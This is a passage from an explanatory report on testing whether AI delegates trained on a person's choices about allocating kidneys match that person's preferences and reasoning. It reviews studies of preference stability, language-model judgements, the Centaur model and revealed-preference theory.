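### Easy questions and clustered errors

Accuracy also depends on how many of the test questions are easy. Suppose a delegate is right on 99% of clear pairs and 65% of close ones. If clear pairs make up 80% of the test, it scores 92%. If they make up 20%, the same delegate scores 72%. The designer should report accuracy separately for clear and close pairs, and classify them by how evenly other people's answers split. Classifying them by the delegate's own scores would hide cases where the delegate is confident and wrong.

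A delegate's errors may also follow a pattern. Imagine two delegates that each get 18 of 180 questions wrong. The first delegate's errors have no pattern, but the second makes 15 of its errors on the 20 pairs in which the patients have similar life-years and waiting times but different numbers of dependents. It has learned to give weight to dependents, although the principal thinks they shouldn't matter. Both delegates are 90% accurate, but the second is wrong in three-quarters of the cases where dependents decide its answer, and its mistakes nearly always hurt patients without dependents.

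To find such patterns, the designer can check, for each criterion, whether the errors favour patients with more of it or patients with less. With only 18 errors, some apparent patterns will be due to chance. New questions aimed at a suspected pattern test it better than searching the same errors again.

### Testing the probabilities

The delegate's probabilities need their own test if it uses them to decide which cases to refer back to the principal. A delegate is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the principal makes each choice. For example, when it gives patients an 80% chance of being chosen, the principal should choose them about 80% of the time.

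Suppose two delegates are each right on 80% of questions. One always gives its predicted choice a probability of 0.80, and the other always gives 0.95. Their average log losses, using the measure from the section on training, are 0.50 and 0.64. Always answering 0.5 gives 0.69, so overconfidence removes most of the second delegate's advantage over that baseline. The second delegate would also refer too few cases to the principal.

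The designer can often fix this without retraining the model. For example, multiplying every score difference by 0.47 turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.80 and leaves every predicted choice the same. The designer should set the multiplier using the validation choices, then use the test choices to check whether the fix worked.

A well-calibrated delegate isn't necessarily useful. If the survey randomly assigns the patients to left and right, a model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions contain no information about the principal. Calibration is also hard to measure for one person. Dividing 180 choices into five equal groups by predicted probability leaves 36 in each, so each group's observed frequency has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

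### The same kidney questions over two weeks

Most of these tests assume that the principal has a preference to match. Boerstler and colleagues examined that assumption by repeating questions across up to ten sessions over two weeks. Most questions compared a random pair of patients, but six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first experiment and twice in the second. Three of the six had an obvious answer, and the other three were meant to divide people. The researchers varied the order of the criteria and swapped the patients' positions.

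Of the 30 people recruited for the first experiment, 19 gave at least 300 answers and were included in the analysis. In the second experiment, 52 of the 82 recruits met the same threshold. For each repeated pair of patients, stability was the share of a participant's answers that went to the patient that participant chose more often, so it ranges from 50% to 100%.

On the obvious pairs, stability was about 99%. On the pairs that divided people, it averaged between 86% and 90%, so participants went against their usual choice 10% to 14% of the time. In one of these pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, was obese and could work longer hours. Participants chose the first patient in 53% of their answers. Average stability was 86%, but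 individual scores ranged from 50% to 100%. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the second experiment were perfectly stable on all six repeated pairs.

Stability is a different measure from repeat agreement. If someone chooses the same patient 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, two of their answers will match only 76% of the time. A delegate that always predicts their more frequent choice would still have an expected accuracy of 86%.

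The best predictor of the changes was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to each person's choices, and stability on the controversial pairs was higher for people whose weighted sums for the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). The logistic choice model assumes this relationship. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the pair above, answers that went against a participant's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. The number of criteria on which the patients differed doesn't explain them either, since one of the obvious pairs differed on all five and had 99% stability.

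### Comparing models from different sessions

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and checked how often two models made the same prediction across all possible pairs of patients, 5.76 million of them in the second experiment. For comparison, they generated answers from a fixed rule. In the second experiment, this rule gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer and broke ties by elderly dependents, then by the other criteria in order. The table gives average agreement for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

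| Models compared | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Artificial rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Even the artificial rule produced models that disagreed on more than 11% of pairs, because a session of about 60 answers isn't enough to identify a rule. Real people's models disagreed on about 20%. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that participants changed how they made decisions between sessions, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because the artificial rule was always applied without error. A person with fixed weights who made occasional mistakes would also produce session models that agree less than the rule's do. A better comparison would simulate answers from each person's fitted weights, with the noise that the logistic formula predicts.

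Models of the same person agreed only about 6 points more often than models of different people. This gap probably understates how distinctive people are, because the models of the same person each learned from a single session, while the models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions. The smaller samples made the single-session models' predictions less reliable.

### Noise, learning or no settled view

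Two principals can be equally unstable for different reasons, and the order of their answers can help tell those reasons apart. Over ten sessions, one principal might choose patient A five times and then patient B five times. Another might answer A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B, A, B. Both have a stability of 50%, but the first gives the same answer in eight of the nine pairs of consecutive sessions, and the second in only two.

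The first pattern suggests that the principal changed their mind. Designers can look for this across all questions by training one model on sessions one to four and another on sessions five to eight, then testing both on the last two sessions. The two models should do about equally well if the principal only slips at random, but the second should do better if their view has shifted. A shift can come from boredom rather than reflection. A bored participant may start looking at only one criterion, in which case their answers will probably also get faster.

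If passing moods affected people's answers, the answers would agree more within a session than between sessions. The second experiment can test for this because participants answer each repeated question twice in a session.

Misclicks seem to have been rare. In the second experiment, participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back on fewer than 2% of the repeated questions. Slips of judgement are harder to identify, but one way is to show the principal both of their answers and ask which they stand by. Someone who slipped should choose readily and give the same answer a week later, while someone without a settled view may change again, be swayed by which patient appears first, or ask not to choose.

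Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients may give different answers while following a stable strategy. The follow-up question suggested earlier, which gives one patient an extra year of life, can help distinguish such a person from someone who is torn.

A delegate should treat these cases differently. If the changes are noise, more answers will average them out. If the principal has changed their mind and confirms it, the delegate should give more weight to recent answers. Some people interviewed about kidney allocation changed their minds while explaining themselves, so even the latest answer may not be final. If the principal has no settled view, the delegate should refer the case to them, because more training data would only help it predict how often they choose each option.

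### Language models on the same dilemmas

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson and colleagues gave language models questions that people had answered in earlier studies. They presented the paper in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several versions of Gemini and DeepSeek. The models had no information about any particular person, so the study tests how well a language model with no extra training can stand in for people in general.

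When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models usually agreed with most people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed less reliably on the number of dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour patients with fewer of them.

Models differed more from people when criteria conflicted. Dickerson and colleagues used the answers of 289 people who had compared eight kinds of patient, each young or old, a rare or frequent drinker, and healthy or with skin cancer in remission. People generally put age before drinking, but they would sometimes choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. On the repeated pairs from Boerstler and colleagues, the models matched people on the obvious pairs, but on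 several of the controversial ones most models chose the patient that most people had rejected, which a test made up of obvious pairs would have missed.

The models' answers were also more uniform than people's. Across 14 questions, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% for each model over 60 runs. This difference matters for a model meant to represent a population. It is less relevant to a personal delegate, because the human figure reflects disagreement between people, and one person may answer quite consistently.

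### Indecision and what fine-tuning repaired

The results on indecision are more relevant to delegates. When Dickerson and colleagues added an option to flip a coin, people used it on most kinds of question, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, though much less than people. Replacing the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" affected a few models, but indecision remained rare among them all.

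It isn't clear what people mean by choosing the coin. Hadi Hosseini, who led the work by Dickerson and colleagues, suggests that they may not want to be responsible for the outcome. A person could have a clear preference and still not want that responsibility, so a delegate that treats every coin flip as a tie may misrepresent the person it acts for.

The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller language models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more from each. Without the coin option, the models' accuracy rose from 54–58% to 69–77%. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, reached 76.7%, about the same as a small neural network (76.6%) and a decision tree (77.6%) trained on the same choices. Fine-tuning also made the models more likely to favour lighter drinkers and patients with more dependents, which people also tended to favour.

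With the coin option, Qwen-3-14B improved from 45% to 66%. None of the four models ever chose the coin before fine-tuning. Afterwards they chose it often, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin. A delegate can therefore be undecided roughly as often as the person but on different questions, so a test should check each answer as well as the overall rate.

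The fine-tuned models are pooled models, which learned from everyone's choices together, so their results can serve as a baseline for the personal models from the previous section. The personal networks scored 82.4%, about six points better than the pooled network, but the personal decision trees scored one point worse than the pooled tree. These comparisons are rough because the test questions differed, but they suggest that a personal model's advantage can depend on the kind of model.

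### Changing the words

A delegate that reads cases as text also needs to be tested on different versions of the same question, because a test question may resemble something in its training data. Psychologists call consistency across such versions parallel-forms reliability, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies this idea to language models. Some models in the kidney study would have failed such a test. When Dickerson and colleagues described patient B before patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in 5 of 14 pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

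Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested the opposite problem, in which a small change in wording changes the meaning. They took 30 moral scenarios from a set for which GPT-3.5's ratings and people's had correlated at 0.95 in an earlier study, and changed a few words or a single letter in each. For example, a person who cuts off an elder's beard to shame him became one who does so to shave him. The study had 374 Americans rate either the original or the altered scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models also rated them, including Centaur, which was trained on millions of choices from psychological experiments.

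| Scenario | People: original | People: altered | GPT-4o-mini: original | GPT-4o-mini: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame / shave him | −2.9 | +0.5 | −3.9 | −3.8 |
| Closing the lift door on an elderly neighbour / mosquito | −2.4 | +1.2 | −3.5 | −3.3 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.6 | −1.4 | +3.9 | +3.8 |

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the altered ones. People's average rating moved by 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 for GPT-4o-mini and about 1.2 for both Centaur and Llama 3.1, the model Centaur was built from. Centaur's training on psychological experiments had therefore made little difference here.

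Some of the altered scenarios are odd, such as one in which a person helps a neighbour paint his dog. A model might treat an odd word as a typing error, although the instructions said that strange wording was deliberate. The models tested were also fairly old or small, and current ones may well notice the changes. The method is still useful because it shows whether a high score depends on familiar wording.

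For a kidney delegate, the designer could change "has two dependents" to "had two dependents" and see whether the delegate's answer changes when the principal's does. If the delegate takes numbers instead of text, the designer could change one value by enough to matter to the principal, such as reducing the expected gain from 15 years to 1.

Even a delegate that passes these tests may differ from people in ways that a single question per case doesn't reveal. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked people and five language models about a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet. The models ranked the doctor's moral character in the same order as people did, but they rated the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did.

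### A checklist of failures

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The delegate has learned only what people in general choose | The majority answer or strangers' models do as well |
| The network's flexibility isn't helping | The weighted sum wins about half of the questions on which the two disagree |
| Test questions have leaked into training, or the ceiling is wrong | Accuracy is well above the ceiling |
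| The test is too easy | Accuracy drops sharply on pairs that divide people |
| The delegate has learned a mistaken rule | Errors cluster around one criterion and favour the same kind of patient |
| The delegate is overconfident | Choices it gives a 95% chance happen much less often |
| The principal's view has changed | A model trained on recent sessions predicts the latest choices better than one trained on early sessions |
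| The delegate is undecided about the wrong cases | It refers cases that the principal finds clear and decides those they find hard |
| The delegate reacts to the wording more than the meaning | Swapping the patients changes its answer, or changing a decisive fact doesn't |

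## Whether a model that predicts choices also models the reasoning

A delegate can match nearly all of a principal's choices and still reach them by different steps. Psychologists encountered this problem more than sixty years ago, when they began fitting weighted sums to clinicians' judgements.

### Formulas that imitate clinicians

In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman argued that a weighted sum could predict a clinician's judgements well without describing how the clinician made them. He called such a model "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so you can't tell from the formula how their atoms are arranged.

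Ten years later, Lewis Goldberg found that the formula could even be more accurate than the clinician. He used data from 29 clinicians, some still in training, who had judged from personality-test scores whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each clinician's judgements, without using the real diagnoses. On average, the clinicians' judgements correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses and the formulas' predictions 0.31, and most formulas were more accurate than the clinician they were fitted to.

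In 1979 Robyn Dawes reported that much cruder weights also worked. For the same patients, random weights with the right signs averaged a correlation of 0.30, and equal weights reached 0.34. When students predicted other students' grades, their predictions reached 0.33, formulas fitted to those predictions 0.50, random weights 0.51 and equal weights 0.60.

These figures measure how well the formulas predicted the truth, whereas a delegate has to predict its principal. But random weights, which don't describe anybody's reasoning, still predicted about as well as weights inferred from real judges. If that can happen, good predictions are weak evidence that a model's weights are the ones a person used.

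### Why different weights give the same answers

Goldberg's result arises because clinicians get tired or distracted and judge similar patients differently on different days. A formula fitted to hundreds of judgements averages out these slips and applies the clinician's usual policy every time. A formula for allocating kidneys can also be more consistent than its principal, but nobody can show in the same way that it chooses better, because there is no diagnosis to check its choices against.

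The success of crude weights has more to do with the criteria. When criteria are correlated, a patient who is ahead on one is usually ahead on the others, so it matters little which gets the most weight. If the differences between patients follow normal distributions and the scores from two sets of weights have a correlation of ρ, the two sets favour the same patient with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π.

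| Weights compared | Same choice, uncorrelated criteria | Same choice, criteria correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 and 1, 1, 1 | 88% | 94% |
| 3, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 3 | 75% | 87% |

Two people who rank the criteria in opposite orders would still agree on 87% of pairs if the criteria were correlated at 0.5. The designers of most kidney surveys vary the criteria independently, which would lower agreement only to 75%. The principal's own mistakes make the remaining differences harder to detect.

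### How people explain their kidney choices

A weighted sum may also be the wrong kind of rule. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public in 2024. Each interviewee considered three pairs of patients and explained their choices. The researchers built one pair around two criteria that the interviewee had called relevant. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which people had often changed their answers to those pairs.

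Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Three considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One of them compared one child losing a parent with two and said that "the suffering is enormous in both situations". The interviewers had mentioned that people on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, and some interviewees then counted waiting time only if it fell in that range. Others ignored differences they thought too small, such as two years on the waiting list. When the choice was hard, eight interviewees decided at least one case by a single criterion, while four gave each patient points.

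People also considered the same criterion for different reasons. Some cared about waiting time because they took a long wait as a sign of urgent need, some because the patient had suffered on dialysis for longer, and some because they thought a queue should be fair. A model could give waiting time the same weight for all of these people and predict their choices equally well. But if a new treatment made dialysis painless, the people who cared about suffering might stop considering the wait, and the delegate could not have predicted this from their earlier choices.

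Four interviewees changed their opinions as they talked. One first said that working hours shouldn't matter, then began using them as a sign of a patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said more information might change their minds. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with significant human oversight. One worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process".

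People's explanations may not match how they decided. When Keswani and colleagues showed the interviewees five possible strategies, many said that assigning weights to the criteria came closest to what they did. Yet half the group had described non-linear rules, and those who preferred weights could give only rough ones. Some described the policy they would recommend to a hospital instead of their own strategy. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people often give plausible reasons for their behaviour that had not influenced it. Three pairs are also too few to check whether someone follows the rule they describe. The interviews are most useful as a source of hypotheses to test on a longer record of choices.

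### A model made of simple rules

Cousins and colleagues built a two-stage model around the kinds of rules the interviewees described. The model first edits each criterion, for example by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "any", and then compares the patients on the edited criteria.

The conditions described in the first section give each patient a single score and turn the difference between two scores into a probability. Cousins and colleagues add a condition about changing two criteria at once. Suppose we know how a principal would respond if a patient had one more dependent, and how they would respond if the patient had waited two years longer. If that is enough to work out the response to both changes together, the score must have this form:

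score = h₁(life-years) + h₂(dependents) + h₃(years waiting)

Each h is a curve for one criterion. It can be a straight line, as in a weighted sum, jump at a threshold, flatten out, or stay at zero for a criterion the principal ignores. A looser version of the condition lets the value of one criterion change the curves for the others. For example, the curve for life-years could be steep for patients without dependents and flat for patients with them.

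The team tested the model on choices that Boerstler and colleagues collected, after removing repeated pairs and sessions in which people failed attention checks. That left 15 people with about 383 choices each in one study and 40 people with about 330 each in the other. The team also simulated five decision-makers who followed known rules, with 1,000 choices each. The table gives average accuracy on choices not used in training.

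| Model fitted to each person | 15 people | 40 people | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic weighted sum | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network given all the facts | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Neural network that scores each patient | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

On real people, the two-stage model and the weighted sum were almost equally accurate. The network that scored each patient separately did badly in the larger study, even though it can learn a weighted sum as a simple case. This suggests a problem with how the network was trained, so poor predictions don't rule out a type of model.

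For one participant in the smaller study, labelled P4, the two-stage model predicted 78% of the test choices and the weighted sum 76%. Both gave most weight to dependents and alcohol, and little to past crimes. But the two-stage model also captured two patterns that the weighted sum can't represent. The first dependent mattered much more to P4 than the second, and years of life gained counted only for patients without dependents.

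If P4 gave the average number of answers, each test used about 115 of them, and a lead of two percentage points is about two answers. The accuracy figures therefore barely favour either model, although the two describe P4 quite differently. One description may still be better than the other, because both models predict the same answer to most of the survey questions, just as the linear and threshold models in the section on training do for patients A and B.

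The simulated deciders are more informative, because their rules are known. One of them gave a point to the patient with more life-years to gain, a point to any patient with dependents, and a point to any patient who had waited more than six years, with random noise added. The two-stage model's curves showed the jumps at the first dependent and at six years. The model predicted 76% of this decider's choices, and the weighted sum, which has no thresholds, predicted 74%. So even when a model finds the thresholds a decider used, its predictions may hardly improve.

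The two-stage model beat the weighted sum and the larger network on four of the five deciders. The fifth counted the criteria in each patient's favour. Counting can lead to circular preferences (see the section on training), which no model with one score per patient can reproduce. At least one interviewee used a version of this rule, so the two-stage model will misdescribe some real people. Cousins and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people recognise their own reasoning in the curves.

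### The dispute over Centaur

The same question has divided psychologists on a much larger scale since *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur, the language model mentioned earlier that learned from psychological experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues started with Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained a small set of additional numbers, 0.15% as many as the original model has. They kept a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted these people's choices better than the other models did, with an average log loss of 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

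Centaur also predicted people's choices well when some of the experiments were changed. It was trained on a planning task about spaceships, and it still predicted well when the story was about magic carpets. It also did well when a game had three options instead of two, and it predicted people's answers better than Llama in logical reasoning, which its training had left out. Binz and colleagues found that the uncertainty in its predictions explained 87% of the variation in people's response times, compared with 77% for the psychological models. When Centaur played one exploration game by itself, it earned about as much as people did.

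However, the comparison with psychological models was not entirely even. Binz and colleagues gave each of those models one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could adapt to a new participant's earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers normally fit psychological models to each individual.

Another criticism, raised by Xie and Zhu in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, is that Centaur may mostly continue patterns in people's answers. Liu and Ding (2026) tested this on four tasks in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* They removed the instructions, removed everything except the participant's choices, or replaced the instructions with an order always to press J. Centaur still beat the psychological models on all four tasks when the instructions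 were removed or replaced, and on two of the four when it had only the choices.

The test with only the choices shows how much a person's earlier answers help predict their next one. The test with the order to press J is less convincing, because the rest of the text still showed a participant who did not always press J, and that was a good reason to ignore the order when predicting their next choice. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text in every comparison, as Liu and Ding acknowledge, so it was using some of what they removed.

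Oh and Gobet argue that tests on four tasks can't separate the effect of an experiment's content from that of the text's recurring layout. In their test on 32 experiments, described in the section on training, smaller models lost most of what they had learned when the content was hidden but the layout was kept. This is evidence against the idea that all such models depend on answer patterns alone, though it doesn't show that they use the content in the way people do.

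Namazova and colleagues tested whether Centaur behaves like a person when it has no human choices to follow. In one game, one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and halfway through they swap. A model that repeats the player's last choice will predict most choices correctly, because players seldom switch, but it may never adjust to the swap when it plays alone. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. The players in this comparison were simulated learners, not people. Centaur also differed from human data in the exploration game, where people explore more when they have more turns left but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported a good match on the same game using different measures, such as total reward.

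Kidney choices give the principal no rewards to learn from, so these failures don't apply directly. A language-model delegate could still fail in a similar way if its prompt included its own past decisions as though the principal had made them. It would then treat an early mistake as evidence of what the principal would choose, and be more likely to repeat it.

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur lacks basic human limits. According to Kritik Bakis' news report *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. In the same report, Jeffrey Bowers points out that an analogue clock and a digital clock can agree on the time, which is close to Hoffman's point about minerals. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that a theory of memory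 should rule out some patterns, such as memories becoming easier to recall over time. Centaur could learn that pattern as readily as the real one if the training data contained it.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a related objection about a task that distinguishes people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Centaur produces a similar mixture of the two behaviours, but it has no explicit mechanism for planning. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find out whether it has learned to do something equivalent.

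Marcel Binz defended Centaur in an interview with The New York Times (2025), saying that it predicts human players better than artificial ones (64% versus 35%), so it must have picked up something important about human cognition. But a model trained on human choices should predict people better than it predicts machines, however it works. Binz's team did not respond to Live Science's questions before it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* In that article, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute says the criticisms don't refute the wider research programme but do "shift the burden of proof".

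Centaur's success on new stories and new games is hard to explain by answer patterns alone, and it is good evidence that the model has learned something general about what people choose. The evidence that it predicts those choices by reasoning as people do is much weaker. Binz and colleagues describe turning the model into a theory of cognition as future work.

### Using a network to find what a theory misses

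A network can help researchers find out how people reason even if it doesn't reason like a person. In 2020, Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths set out a method for this called scientific regret minimization. Researchers usually improve a simple model by studying its largest errors, but many of those errors are due only to people's slips. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a network on a very large set of choices and looked for cases where the simple model's predictions differed from the network's.

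Suppose a weighted sum predicts a 70% chance that the principal will choose patient A, but the principal chooses B. That could easily be noise. If a network trained on many similar choices also gives A about a 70% chance, the weighted sum probably needs no correction. If the network gives A only a 20% chance, people choose B in such cases for some reason that the weighted sum doesn't capture.

Agrawal and colleagues tried this on driverless-car dilemmas from the Moral Machine. The comparison led them to add moral principles to their simple model, and they then used new data to confirm three of the patterns they had found. One of these, an "age of responsibility", concerns how far people hold pedestrians of different ages responsible for crossing illegally.

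The method needs a lot of data, and Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur when researchers have little data of their own. They tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products, each with a positive or negative rating from four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, suggested that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5 on a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better.

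In the cases that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict order of steps with a weighted average of the two rules. This short formula reduced the misfit to 71.7 and did as well as Centaur.

They conclude that people combine rules of thumb instead of adding up weighted ratings, but the two are hard to tell apart. In their equations, counting positive ratings gives the experts weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, while following the most reliable expert gives 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. An equal average of those two scores has weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, which is also a weighted sum. On that reading, the comparison is evidence against the weights an earlier study had proposed (0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6), but it doesn't show whether people combine two rules or add up ratings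 with different weights, so Hoffman's problem applies to the improved model too.

Researchers have since automated more of the process. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from experiments on simulated participants. Centaur simulated 25 participants for each experiment, and some of the theories also held for real people. Testing on people is essential because a theory built on Centaur's choices might describe Centaur rather than people.

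The network for a kidney delegate would have to learn from many principals, because one person's 600 choices are too few to separate slips from real patterns. The designer could then check whether a pattern found in the group also improves predictions for the principal the delegate represents.

### Evidence about the steps themselves

Since ordinary test questions separate different processes so poorly, the designer has to look for evidence on which those processes would differ.

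Response times can help distinguish between two processes that lead to the same choice. Suppose one patient has two more dependents and the other would gain 10 more years of life. With the weights used throughout, a principal who adds everything up slightly favours the patient with dependents, by 1.2 to 1.0, and should take a while to decide. A principal who looks at dependents first and stops there would choose the same patient quickly. If the gap in life-years shrinks from 10 to 1, the first principal should decide faster because the choice is now easy, while the second should take about as long as before.

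Cousins and colleagues included a drift-diffusion model, which uses response times and assumes that evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a choice. It predicted 89% and 88% of people's choices in the two studies, no better than the weighted sum. But it also predicts how long a choice will take, which gives researchers another way to test it. A single person's response times are noisy, though, and also depend on reading speed and fatigue.

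Explanations are more useful if the designer collects them before fitting the model and turns them into predictions. For example, if a principal says that having dependents matters but the number of dependents doesn't, they should choose a patient with one dependent about as often as an otherwise identical patient with three. The designer can also show the principal several fitted curves, some of them from other people, and ask which one is theirs. If the principal saw only their own curve, they might accept it because it looked reasonable.

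The most direct evidence comes from new questions on which the candidate rules disagree. The table compares a weighted sum, a threshold model that gives 1.2 points for having any dependents, and a rule that counts the criteria on which each patient is ahead. It lists each patient's life-years gained, dependents and years waiting, in that order.

| Patient F | Patient G | Weighted sum | Threshold model | Counting |
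|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 1, 3 | 12, 3, 4 | G (65%) | F (65%) | G |
| 24, 1, 3 | 4, 2, 4 | F (77%) | F (86%) | G |

Each rule gives a different pair of answers. One answer to each question wouldn't show which rule the principal uses, because the principal may make a mistake, but about 20 pairs like the one in the top row would usually be enough to tell the weighted sum from the threshold model. The designer should write down each model's predictions before asking, because it is easy to adjust a model that predicted wrongly until it fits the answers.

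A rule that passes such tests has outperformed only the alternatives that somebody thought of. Still, if it predicts choices on questions designed to prove it wrong, gets response times roughly right, and matches what the principal said beforehand, that is far stronger evidence that it models the principal's reasoning than a high score on random pairs would be.

### When prediction alone is enough

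Many uses don't need a model of people's reasoning. Cousins and colleagues give the example of online recommendations, where it may be enough to predict what people will do. Namazova and colleagues argue that simulated participants can be useful without explaining anything, as long as they behave like people. AlphaFold, likewise, predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

Predicting choices is enough when new cases resemble the test cases, when someone will notice mistakes and can easily correct them, and when nobody is entitled to an explanation. A delegate that sorts a principal's reading list meets all three conditions.

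A kidney delegate meets few of these conditions. A patient who didn't get the kidney can reasonably ask why, and the decision can't be reversed after the operation. No later result proves the choice right either, so Cousins and colleagues argue that people have to be able to inspect the decision process itself. Their two-stage model allows this even where it predicts no better than a network. If one of its curves counts a patient's crimes against them, a principal can see that and object before it affects anyone. With a network, they might have to wait for a decision that looks wrong.

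## Whether past choices can stand for a person's moral judgement

A delegate that correctly predicted its principal's choice between any two patients would pass all the accuracy tests described so far. It might still misrepresent the principal's moral judgement, because people sometimes choose against their own views and sometimes hold views they would give up if they knew more.

### Choosing what you don't prefer

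Economists have long argued about whether a preference is anything more than a pattern of choices. In the older theory, people's choices follow from their preferences, which may reflect how much satisfaction different things bring them. Revealed preference theory, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, treats a preference ordering as a formal summary of someone's choices, whatever the motives behind them. On this view, a delegate that predicted every choice would have captured the principal's preferences completely.

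The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised this view in his classic paper *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). He discusses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Two people who feel bound not to betray each other will stay silent. An observer who inferred their preferences from their behaviour would wrongly conclude that they don't mind risking a longer sentence, but they are accepting that risk to follow a moral rule.

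For a kidney delegate, a choice made from duty may be what the designer wants, since it expresses the principal's morality rather than their tastes. Habit and false belief are more of a problem. A bored principal may fall back on a single criterion, as mentioned in the section on testing. Another may give lower priority to patients who drink, believing that drinking ruined their kidneys. If a patient's kidney disease is inherited, that belief is false, and the principal might drop the penalty on learning this, but a delegate built only from the choices will keep applying it.

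Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that choices alone can't show whether a person is consistent. One of his examples is a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes an apple when there are two. The guest has chosen nothing over an apple, then an apple over nothing. This breaks a standard rule of consistent choice, but it makes sense to anyone who knows that taking the last apple is rude.

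A delegate acts on a person's behalf, so it matters whether the person would stand by the choices it copies. In a 2008 essay defending revealed preference, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that "preference" in economics is a technical term for what choices show, and that economists need make no claims about people's minds. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict how much coffee people will buy.

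The other answer is to describe the options in more detail. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, so the guest is consistent after all. This works, but someone has to decide which differences count. If a principal chooses patient A on Monday and patient B on Friday, nobody would say that "A on a Monday" and "A on a Friday" are different options. We rule that out because we know the day doesn't matter morally, and we didn't learn that from the choices.

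### Telling values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a designer cannot separate a principal's values from their mistakes by studying their choices more closely, without making further assumptions. They imagine an observer who already predicts a person's behaviour perfectly, so that watching for longer would add nothing. The observer tries to split the behaviour into a reward function, which lists how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors.

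For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that behaviour.

The running example shows the problem on a small scale. The principal's choices fit weights of 0.10 per life-year, 0.60 per dependent and 0.20 per year of waiting, which put patient B ahead of patient A by 0.9. Here are three accounts of why:

- The principal holds exactly these values and makes only random slips.
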